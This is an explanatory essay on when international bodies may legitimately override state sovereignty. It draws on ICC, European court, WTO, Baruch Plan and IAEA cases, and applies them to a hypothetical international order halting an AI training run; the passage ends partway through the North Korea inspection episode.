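# When may an international body legitimately override a state's sovereignty?

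## What does it mean to override a state's sovereignty?

International law rests mostly on agreement between states. Many treaties set up courts, inspectorates, or councils to run them. Some of these bodies can issue decisions that a government must follow even if it objects at the time. An international court may find that a country has broken its obligations, and the United Nations (UN) may order its members to cut off trade with a state. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about what, if anything, gives an outside body the right to do this.

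The same argument now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups of researchers have proposed an international agency that could inspect data centres and order a halt to the training of a new AI model. No such agency exists, but if one did, it would eventually face a government that wanted the training to continue.

An international body overrides a state's sovereignty when it makes a decision that binds or coerces the state against its present will. This can happen even when the government agreed years earlier to the rule it now opposes.

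### Four things called sovereignty

Daniel Philpott, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, defines the term as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, which is more than the power to compel obedience. Supremacy means that nobody has authority over the holder, who has a legal claim to be free from outsiders' commands. Sovereignty need not cover every area of policy. Philpott's example is the European Union, whose member states are sovereign over defence, while many of them share control of currency and trade policy with EU authorities.

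People use the word "sovereignty" to mean several things, and the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguished four of them in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control the movement of goods, money, people, diseases and ideas across the border. Domestic sovereignty concerns who holds authority inside the state and how well officials control what happens there. Vattelian sovereignty, which Krasner named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from the territory. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can make treaties. A state can have one kind without another. During the Cold War, for example, the communist states of eastern Europe had full recognition while the Soviet Union interfered heavily in their domestic institutions.

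A command from outside undermines a state's Vattelian sovereignty. If a foreign agency tells a government to shut down a data centre, an external authority is operating inside the territory, although the government keeps its police, its customs posts and its seat at the UN. Whether the command also undermines international legal sovereignty depends on how it came about. States often use their treaty-making power to give up some autonomy, as the EU's members did when they created a common court. On Krasner's account, an outsider that imposes institutions on an unwilling state violates both kinds of sovereignty. So "loss of sovereignty", a common phrase in arguments about international agencies, can mean either that a state chose to give up some autonomy or that an outsider took it without consent.

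Krasner also argues that the model has been breached for as long as it has existed. Every major peace treaty since 1648 contained breaches, and in the nineteenth century committees of foreign bondholders regulated financial affairs in some Balkan states. An intrusive agency would therefore not be breaking a rule that states had always kept. But the frequency of these breaches is not evidence that anyone had a right to commit them.

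The Charter of the United Nations, its 1945 founding treaty, puts the Vattelian idea into law. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", which means that states hold the same basic legal rights regardless of their size or military strength. Article 2(7) denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but adds that this principle "shall not prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII". Under that chapter, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, responds to threats to peace.

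Article 2(7) protects a state's domestic affairs from UN intervention only until the Security Council finds a threat to peace and decides on enforcement. From then on, the domestic character of the matter is no defence. The article also restrains only the UN, so the limits on an agency with its own treaty would have to come from that treaty. It covers matters "essentially" within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and governments can disagree about which matters those are. A computation that a company runs in its own building, on home soil, looks clearly domestic, but a neighbouring government that fears the resulting model will say it is not, and the wording does not settle the dispute.

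### One training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Large numbers of specialised chips process a body of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a run needs a licence or monitoring, or is forbidden.

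There is no agreement on how much computation should be allowed for training an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, found numerical limits in only four, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Monitoring under the same draft starts at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips reach in about a week. At that pace, 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ in a week.

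The count of arithmetic operations is a proxy for risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adopts the phrase "initial filter" to describe its use in identifying models that may pose a high risk. People also disagree about what to count. Some would include only pre-training, the long first phase, while others would add post-training (the later refinement of the model) and even the computation used to run the model.

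Suppose a company in a country called Arcadia is building a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, of which 9 × 10²³ is for pre-training and 3 × 10²³ is for post-training. An international body wants the company to stop.

### Orders, advice and force

An agency uses practical authority if it orders the run to stop and Arcadia's government complies because of the order. Telling the government that the run is dangerous, as a panel of scientists might, doesn't involve practical authority, and neither does cutting the power.

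The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis to distinguish advice, which is a reason to believe something, from a directive, which is a reason to do something. Arcadia's ministers may read the scientists' report, ask their own experts and reject it, and at worst they have made a mistake. A body that issues a halt order claims that the ministers' disagreement no longer decides the matter. To obey, as the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff put it, is to do what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it". Most theorists accept that such a reason is content-independent, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the order and not from the order's merits. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that it is pre-emptive, replacing at least some of the reasons the subject would otherwise have acted on. If Arcadia's engineers have an excellent case that the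 model is safe, the government may use that case to appeal a valid order, but may not act on it while the order is in force.

Pre-emption has a limited scope. A manager's authority to decide which task an employee does first does not include the authority to order something immoral. Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, observe that international bodies typically claim final authority over one subject, whereas states claim it over virtually all. An AI agency would presumably claim it over training runs but not over Arcadia's taxes or schools. The agency and Arcadia would still both claim final authority over training runs.

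A threat of force changes what a government does by making refusal worse for it, but creates no duty to comply. An authority may keep force in reserve for those who disobey, but a body that only threatens has no authority, however reliably governments comply.

Someone may be justified in stopping an act without having authority, the power to impose duties, over the person who commits it, though people easily confuse the two. A passenger may grab the wheel from a drunk bus driver without being the driver's superior. Similarly, one could think it right to stop Arcadia's run in an emergency and still deny that Arcadia owed anybody obedience. Arguments from catastrophe often show at most that such an intervention is justified. A standing agency would also need authority, because it would issue orders year after year to governments that disagree with it about the danger.

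A government's motives for ignoring an international body's order don't settle whether it does wrong. Realists in international relations would call this whole discussion irrelevant. In the simple version of realism that Christiano and Sciaraffa describe, states care about relative advantage and very little about an institution's moral standing. That may be an accurate account of what motivates states.

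### Legal, legitimate, accepted, just

In 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanian majority in Kosovo. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo called the intervention "illegal but legitimate".

Legality depends on the rules in force, and the commission found the campaign illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The Council could hardly have done so, since Russia had committed to vetoing any enforcement action. Normative legitimacy concerns whether an action is right, regardless of the rules. The commission did not believe that diplomacy could have ended the struggle, because the minimum demands of Belgrade and of the Kosovo Albanians were irreconcilable.

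Perceived legitimacy depends only on what people believe. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean the belief that makes people willing to obey. In this sense, the bombing was legitimate to some governments and illegitimate to others. Justice concerns whether people end up with what they are owed. A person can believe that the campaign left Kosovo's Albanians with more of what they were owed and still object that a group of Western governments had no right to decide the matter by themselves.

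The commission's verdict is one body's judgement, and it covers less than the word "legitimate" suggests. The commission held that NATO was justified in using force, which does not imply that Belgrade had a duty to obey NATO. Anyone who cites Kosovo in support of an international agency with standing powers must still show that states would have a duty to obey that agency.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an institution can be just but illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought that a just institution is always legitimate, though an unjust one can be too. Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. Both were writing about states, but if Pettit's view applies beyond them, an AI agency whose orders were just could still lack the right to give them.

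### Five degrees of intrusion

Outside authority over Arcadia's training run can be mild or harsh. In the mildest case, Arcadia has ratified a treaty that bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and the company's plan exceeds the limit. If the government is willing to stop the run, there is no override. If a newly elected government wants the model, it must still comply, under the old rule that states must keep their treaties. An agency that insists on this holds the state to its earlier decision against its current wishes. Krasner would class the treaty as a contract. Each ruler gives up some autonomy on condition that the others do the same, and each joins voluntarily because they expect to be better off with the treaty than without it.

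Now suppose that the limit was 10²⁵ when Arcadia joined, so that the run was lawful. The members later vote to lower it to 10²⁴, over Arcadia's opposition. Arcadia accepted the voting procedure but never the new limit, and theorists of consent have to say how far accepting the procedure counts as accepting the limit. The situation is plausible, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also have thresholds change with the technology.

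A court can bind Arcadia without any change in the rule. Suppose the treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ but doesn't specify what to count. Arcadia counts only pre-training, gets 9 × 10²³ and declares that it complies. The judges also count post-training and find a breach. Arcadia loses the final say over what its own promise means. It is debatable whether this intrudes more than the vote. The judges apply a rule that Arcadia accepted, but Arcadia has no vote among them and nothing to offer in exchange for their votes.

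The case is different if Arcadia has never joined the treaty and the members declare its run forbidden anyway, because they have no earlier agreement to point to. On the standard legal view that Christiano and Sciaraffa set out, states must keep their treaty promises, follow general custom, and respect a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on genocide. A state that persistently objects to a custom is not bound by it. Article 2(6) of the UN Charter is something like an exception, since it requires the UN to ensure that even non-members act on its principles as far as peace and security require.

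Physical enforcement is the harshest form of override. Outsiders seize the chips, cut the power or blockade the ports, whatever the government has decided. International bodies rarely do this themselves. They mostly authorise states to act, so a halt order against Arcadia would probably depend on another country's willingness to carry it out.

Force can also come earlier in this sequence, however. Arcadia might have agreed by treaty that inspectors could switch off its machines, while a country outside the treaty might face only a declaration. An international body therefore needs to justify separately how far its decision departs from a state's consent and what means it uses to back that decision.

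Theorists have proposed five main conditions that might justify overriding a state's sovereignty. The first is consent, meaning that the state agreed at some point and in some form. The second is results, meaning that the body earns its authority by achieving what states cannot achieve alone. The third is democratic control, meaning that the people who live under the decisions have some control over them. The fourth is fair terms between strong and weak states, both when they negotiate the rules and when the rules take effect. The fifth is accountability, which requires those who give the orders to explain themselves to someone who can judge and sanction them.

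## By what right do international courts overrule governments?

A government that loses in an international court has usually agreed, years earlier, to let that court judge it. The judges decide that a particular act broke the rules. Their claim to authority therefore rests partly on the state's consent and partly on their impartial interpretation of a rule the state accepted. Critics of the four courts below object either that a state never agreed to the court's power or that the judges made a new rule and called it an interpretation.

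### How a case reaches the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 12 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, it has jurisdiction if the suspect is a national of a party or if the alleged crime took place on a party's territory, though narrower rules apply to aggression. A state that is not a party can also accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration.

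Article 13 lists three ways to start a case. A party can refer a situation to the court, the UN Security Council can refer one, or the prosecutor can begin an investigation with the judges' permission. A Council referral needs neither of the links in Article 12, so it can cover crimes that a non-party's nationals commit in their own country. Article 17 makes a case inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Under this principle, called complementarity, the ICC acts only where national courts are unwilling or unable to.

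Libya has never joined the International Criminal Court, but the court has a case against Osama Elmasry Njeem, whom prosecutors accuse of murder and torture in Tripoli's prisons. According to the court's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I confirms Court’s jurisdiction in Njeem case* (2026), all three judges found that they had jurisdiction, though for different reasons. Two relied on the Security Council's 2011 referral of Libya, which did not require Libya's consent. The third relied on Libya's own consent, given in a declaration. The judges have not yet decided whether proceedings in Libya make the case inadmissible.

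The court can issue arrest warrants and sentence people to prison, up to life, but it has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. If a member refuses, the judges can find that it broke its obligations and report it to the Assembly of States Parties, where the members meet. In March 2026 the judges made such a finding against Tajikistan because it had not arrested Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, during a visit. Tajikistan gave notice in November that it was leaving the treaty. Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) reports that no official document gives the dispute as the reason.

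### The trial of a former president

Rodrigo Duterte was president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022. Prosecutors hold him responsible for dozens of murders in a campaign against drug suspects, a sample of the thousands of killings they attribute to it. In March 2018, when the International Criminal Court was already looking into the killings, he ordered the Philippines to withdraw from the Rome Statute. The withdrawal took effect a year later. According to MindaNews' *Duterte’s trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026* (2026), the case covers November 2011 to March 2019, when the Philippines was a party to the statute.

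Duterte's lawyer argued that the International Criminal Court lost its jurisdiction when the Philippines left. NZ Herald's *Duterte charged with crimes against humanity at international court* reports that the court maintains it can still try crimes from before the withdrawal. The court has the better argument. If leaving ended jurisdiction over past crimes, a leader under investigation could end the investigation by withdrawing his country, and the commitment it made when it joined would protect nobody from him.

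Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague the same night. He pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November 2026. Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026) reports that a verdict is unlikely before 2028. His lawyers deny that the state had a policy of killing and say the deaths do not meet the threshold for crimes against humanity.

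The court overrode the government that Duterte led by carrying on after he had withdrawn the Philippines from membership. But the government in office in 2025 helped to deliver him, and the Associated Press' *ICC trial for ex-Philippine President Duterte to start in November* (2026) describes Philippine authorities hunting for his former police chief, who is also wanted in The Hague. The case is strong evidence that a state's earlier consent can still bind it after it changes its mind. Because the later government cooperated, the case doesn't show that the court can take a leader from a government determined to keep him.

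### Nationals of states that never joined

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Israel is not a party to the Rome Statute, but Palestine joined in 2015, and the judges base their jurisdiction on the alleged crimes having taken place on Palestinian territory. In 2021 a panel ruled by two votes to one that Palestine counts as a state for the statute's purposes, without deciding whether it is a state in general international law.

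The territorial rule was a compromise. Kaul's *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction* describes its drafting as a conflict between universality and state sovereignty. Germany wanted the court to be able to try these crimes wherever they happened, while the United States wanted to require the consent of the suspect's own state. South Korea proposed several alternative links, any one of which would be enough for jurisdiction, and the final text kept territory and nationality.

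*The court that forgot the law*, a JNS opinion article defending Israel's position, objects that a treaty cannot bind a state that did not join it. This principle is well established and appears in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The usual reply is that France may try a foreign tourist who commits murder there, whatever her own government thinks, so it may also agree with other states to have a common court try her. Her country acquires no duties under that agreement. Israel likewise has no treaty duty to hand over Netanyahu, although states that joined the International Criminal Court have a duty to arrest him if he visits.

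The article answers that a state can delegate only a power it has, and that the Palestinian Authority received no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis under the Oslo Accords, the 1990s agreements between Israel and the Palestinian leadership. The ICC's prosecutors say that accepting the statute is not delegation at all. The article calls this a way to conjure up jurisdiction that no state involved has. A more modest reply to the article is that the accords restricted how the Authority could use its jurisdiction but left the underlying right intact, though this depends on a disputed reading of the accords.

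The tourist comparison is also weaker for a sitting prime minister than for a private killer, because judging how he conducted a war partly means judging his state's policy. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that national courts may not try another country's serving foreign minister, but that an international court with jurisdiction may be able to. The ICC's appeal judges went further in 2019, holding that even the head of a non-party state has no immunity before them. Yet if France could not arrest a visiting prime minister on its own, it needs to explain how signing a treaty with other states gave it that power. The territorial reply is enough to justify trying soldiers and most officials, but trying serving leaders also depends on the court's claim about immunity, which many governments reject.

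Israel has appealed on jurisdiction. In September 2026, the deputy prosecutor said the case was still proceeding, according to *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026), in which the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times relayed a CNN interview. But a month earlier, *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026), on the international lawyers' blog Opinio Juris, had found no sign that prosecutors meant to take the next step, asking judges to confirm the charges.

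### Sanctions, departures and selective justice

The United States, which is also not a member of the court, objects to the Israeli warrants and to an investigation that could reach Americans who served in Afghanistan. It had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself. American companies have six months to end their dealings with the court. Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* lists banking, insurance and Microsoft software among the services at risk, and reports that the Netherlands has asked the European Union to prepare a measure that could forbid European companies from complying with the sanctions.

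Six weeks later the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that state consent and officials' immunities were "of paramount importance". International Business Times UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit* points out that the declaration changed no law and that Putin called it non-binding. The three states could not withdraw from the court because they had never joined it.

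Seven of the International Criminal Court's 125 members had begun the year-long process of leaving by November 2026, according to van den Berg's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, and their reasons differ. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reported that Chad announced its exit four days after an American official telephoned to ask it to reconsider its membership. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger accuse the court of "neocolonial repression". Hungary gave notice under one prime minister, but the next cancelled it days before the country would have left. Ukraine joined the court in 2025.

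Most of the court's early investigations concerned African countries. Quell adds that most of those countries had asked for the court's involvement, and quotes a lawyer who thinks that the three military governments simply want to avoid accountability. Both points are fair, but they don't fully answer the charge of selective prosecution, because the rules themselves are partly selective. A powerful state can stay out of the treaty, and a permanent member of the Security Council can also veto any referral of its own conduct. Libya stayed out of the treaty but had no veto. The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu show that prosecutors are willing to pursue the powerful and their allies, but the former national leaders who have appeared before the court for crimes allegedly committed in office are Duterte and Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, whom the judges acquitted.

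A court claims obedience because it applies one rule to everybody, so its claim is weaker if militarily strong countries can escape the rule. This selectivity does not make Duterte innocent, because whether others are prosecuted has no bearing on what he did.

### Prisoners' votes in the United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. Any person can bring a complaint against a member state after going through that state's own courts. The judges can find a violation and award compensation, and governments promise to carry out the judgment. A committee of ministers from the member states supervises whether they do. Neither the judges nor the committee can strike down a national law.

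John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter when he challenged the British law that barred convicted prisoners from voting. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2)* (2005), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by twelve votes to five. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to hold free elections but does not mention prisoners or an individual right to vote, which the court had inferred in an earlier case. The judges accepted that Britain could restrict the right, but they condemned a ban that applied to every convicted prisoner, whatever the offence or the length of the sentence. They also found no evidence that Parliament had ever properly debated whether the ban was still justified.

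The central issue in the dispute was the margin of appreciation, the room the court leaves each state to decide how to protect a right. The court allows a wider margin where European countries differ than where they largely agree. The majority thought Britain had a wide margin but had exceeded it. The dissenting judges warned their colleagues against acting as legislators.

Parliament then debated the ban, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep it. The vote weakened the argument that nobody had considered the matter, but a majority's considered view is a weak defence when the complaint is about excluding a minority from the vote. A year later the Strasbourg judges upheld an Italian ban that depended on the seriousness of the crime, but they refused to overturn *Hirst*. They also declined to award damages to the British prisoners who complained, so the government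 faced little penalty for defying the court.

In 2017 the British government offered to let prisoners vote while on temporary release or home curfew, but kept the ban in the statute. It estimated that the change for temporary release would affect up to a hundred people at any one time. The committee of ministers accepted this and closed the case in 2018, thirteen years after the judgment. Britain had formally complied, but almost everybody in prison still could not vote, and it is hard to believe that the majority in 2005 intended this result.

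Britain also pressed for a change to the system. Protocol 15, which took effect in 2021, added to the Convention's preamble a statement that states have the primary responsibility for protecting rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation under the court's supervision. Governments can now cite the treaty for a doctrine the judges had developed themselves, but the court still makes the final decision.

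### A German court against the EU's court

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has much stronger powers. National judges send it questions about EU law and must follow the answers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a member state there, and the court can impose fines. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day in a dispute over judicial discipline, and when Poland did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

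The European Court of Justice has held since the 1960s that EU law prevails over national law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts this unless an EU body plainly exceeds the EU's powers. The EU has only the powers its members gave it, so in the German court's view such a body acts without authority, and German institutions must not follow it.

The two positions came into conflict over the European Central Bank's bond purchases. From 2015, the bank bought about two trillion euros of public-sector bonds. German claimants argued that this was economic policy, which the EU treaties leave mostly to governments. The German court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which ruled in 2018 that the purchases were lawful. On 5 May 2020, the German judges rejected that ruling by seven votes to one. They held that the Court of Justice had barely examined whether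 the purchases were proportionate to their economic side effects, and that both the programme and the ruling upholding it exceeded EU powers. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified its decision within three months.

The European Central Bank supplied documents about its reasoning through the Bundesbank, the German parliament said in July 2020 that it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German constitutional court rejected a request to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission had begun a case against Germany but dropped it in December 2021, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent a repetition. But a government cannot promise how independent judges will rule, and the German court never gave up its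 claim.

So each court still considers itself the final judge of where EU powers end. The German position has merit, because limits on a body's powers may not hold if that body decides how far they extend. But the EU had 27 members in 2020, and if each member's highest court could decide where EU powers end, a common rule would mean something different in each country. The EU's own judges have similarly resisted a higher body, in the *Kadi* cases on UN sanctions.

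### The trade court that ran out of judges

Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts its dispute system when it joins. A panel hears complaints, for instance that a tariff breaks the trade agreements. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. Its rulings took effect unless all WTO members, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the losing state did not change its policy, the winner could get permission to impose tariffs in return, but the loser faced no fine.

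Appointments to the Appellate Body, by contrast, required consensus, so any one country could block them, and from 2017 the United States blocked them all. When two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal. That member left in November 2020.

American complaints began well before the first Trump administration. In 2016 Barack Obama's government opposed the reappointment of a South Korean member of the Appellate Body because of his rulings. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) collected the objections: the body missed its ninety-day deadline, reviewed facts when it should have reviewed only law, and treated its past decisions as precedents. The main objection was that it had created obligations that members had never negotiated, although the agreement forbids rulings that add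 to members' obligations. One example was "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports that ignores the sales made at a fair price. American negotiators believed that the agreement allowed zeroing, but the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled that it did not.

The charge of overreach has some force there, because the text was ambiguous and required panels to respect any permissible reading by national authorities. But appeals exist to resolve ambiguous texts, and the judges had to rule. The American remedy also went far beyond the complaint. It removed the appeal for every member, including those that had no objection to the body, and it is hard to reconcile with the agreement's instruction to fill vacancies as they arise.

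At the end of 2025, all seven seats on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body were still empty. Panels continue to rule on disputes, but a government that loses can block the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing, because nobody can hear the appeal. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did it in 2023 over its steel tariffs. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

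### What researchers have found about backlash

*Backlash against international courts* (2018), by Mikael Rask Madsen, Pola Cebulak and Micha Wiebusch, distinguishes two kinds of resistance. Pushback is opposition to particular rulings or a line of case law, and it leaves the court's authority in place. Backlash is an attack on the court itself, aimed at changing it fundamentally or shutting it down. This is a framework for comparing courts rather than a statistical test, but it fits these cases quite well. Britain's long refusal over prisoners' votes was pushback, while the American campaigns against the Appellate Body and the ICC are backlash. The German judgment is harder to place because it rejected one ruling on a ground that could be used against many others.

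In *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* (2020), Erik Voeten compared episodes in which governments tried to leave a court or reduce its powers. Populist governments were prominent among them. Voeten argues that courts often protect people whom populist leaders campaign against, such as unpopular minorities or owners of large estates, so an adverse judgment lets the leader claim that foreign judges are thwarting the people. But populism is not the whole explanation, as the Obama administration's part in the WTO dispute shows.

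*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (2016), by Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer, compares three regional courts that had each angered a government. Gambia tried to restrict the West African court's power over human rights and failed. Kenya obtained changes to the East African court, but the court survived. Zimbabwe lost a case brought by white farmers whose land it had taken, then persuaded its neighbours to suspend the Southern African tribunal. The neighbours later agreed to end individuals' access to it. The outcome depended largely on whether regional officials, lawyers and civil society groups had the chance to organise a defence before the governments decided.

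Three courts are a small sample, and research on backlash naturally focuses on courts in trouble, so it covers fewer of the cases in which governments lost and quietly complied. These studies also measure political support, and the presidents' decision to close the Southern African tribunal does not show that its ruling against Zimbabwe was wrong on the merits.

### Why a ruling might bind

Arcadia's dispute with its treaty partners over whether post-training counts towards the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP shows why an impartial judge is better than letting either side decide. Arcadia could interpret its promise to suit itself, and its partners could use the treaty against a competitor. This gives Arcadia a reason to obey a ruling even if it thinks the ruling is mistaken. A court can therefore extend the authority of a promise to disputes that the states did not foresee when they made it.

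A court's power to interpret a state's promises has limits. If the judges lowered the threshold to 10²³ because the technology had become more dangerous, they might well be right about the danger, but they would no longer be interpreting what Arcadia had promised. The line between interpreting and legislating is hard to draw, and governments tend to say a court has crossed it after they lose. The zeroing dispute and *Hirst* are both close to that line.

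A national parliament that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can usually pass another statute, but states have no such easy remedy against an international court. Amending the European Convention or the EU treaties requires every member to ratify. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they had never done so by the time the Appellate Body stopped working. A government that believes the judges have gone wrong is left to refuse compliance, withdraw or attack the court. International judges would have a stronger claim to obedience if the states they bind had a workable way to correct them that no state could use alone.

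## When have states accepted inspection or coercion from outside?

International courts mostly judge what states have already done, which is too late if a government can build and use a new weapon in the meantime. For the most dangerous technologies, governments have turned to inspectors, who can look for a breach while there is still time to stop it, and to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise war. An agency with power over Arcadia's training run would have to find the run and then stop it. States have accepted inspectors fairly often but have rarely given an outside body the power to order them to stop.

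### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch addressed the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority would be legally allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

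Baruch thought that international ownership of dangerous plants would make inspection easier. If a treaty lets states run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge what each plant is for. Under his plan, a dangerous plant owned by anyone other than the international authority would be a violation in itself. He admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work would need regular revision, as a compute threshold would.

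The ownership scheme came from an earlier American report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Baruch added treaty penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the Authority's work, and a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

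Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each side wanted the other to go first. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky later argued that the United States would dominate the Authority because it could always count on a majority.

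On 30 December 1946, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, 1946). Gromyko objected that ending the veto over punishments contradicted the UN Charter and undermined the Security Council, though he accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote. The commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

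A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a study of documents from Stalin's archive, says that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the Americans saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and refused to give up their atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

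The Soviet worry about being outvoted was still reasonable, since ten of the commission's twelve members had just voted with the United States. Washington sacrificed little by giving up the veto if it expected to win the votes. The American offer is therefore weak evidence that a strong state will accept coercion, especially since the United States never had to honour it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who write about AI tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, though Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024. Such control would face the same dispute over who goes first, because the leading country in AI would want to see the controls working before it gave up its lead.

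### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has far weaker powers than Baruch's Authority. It checks what governments do with nuclear material, but it cannot order them to close a plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its parties, except the five it recognises as nuclear powers, to accept the agency's safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

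Nuclear inspections based on a state's own declaration work only if the declaration is complete. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the IAEA's member states approved a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

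If inspectors cannot get answers, the IAEA's director general takes the matter to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no state holding a veto, and report it to the Security Council. The agency depends on the Council for coercion, which any of the Council's five permanent members can veto.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

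North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over about three years, so the country might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and samples from them could have settled the question.

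In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites. The agency can ask for one when a state's own information is inadequate. It had carried one out in Romania the year before, but Romania's new government had invited it. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and the agency's Board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests.

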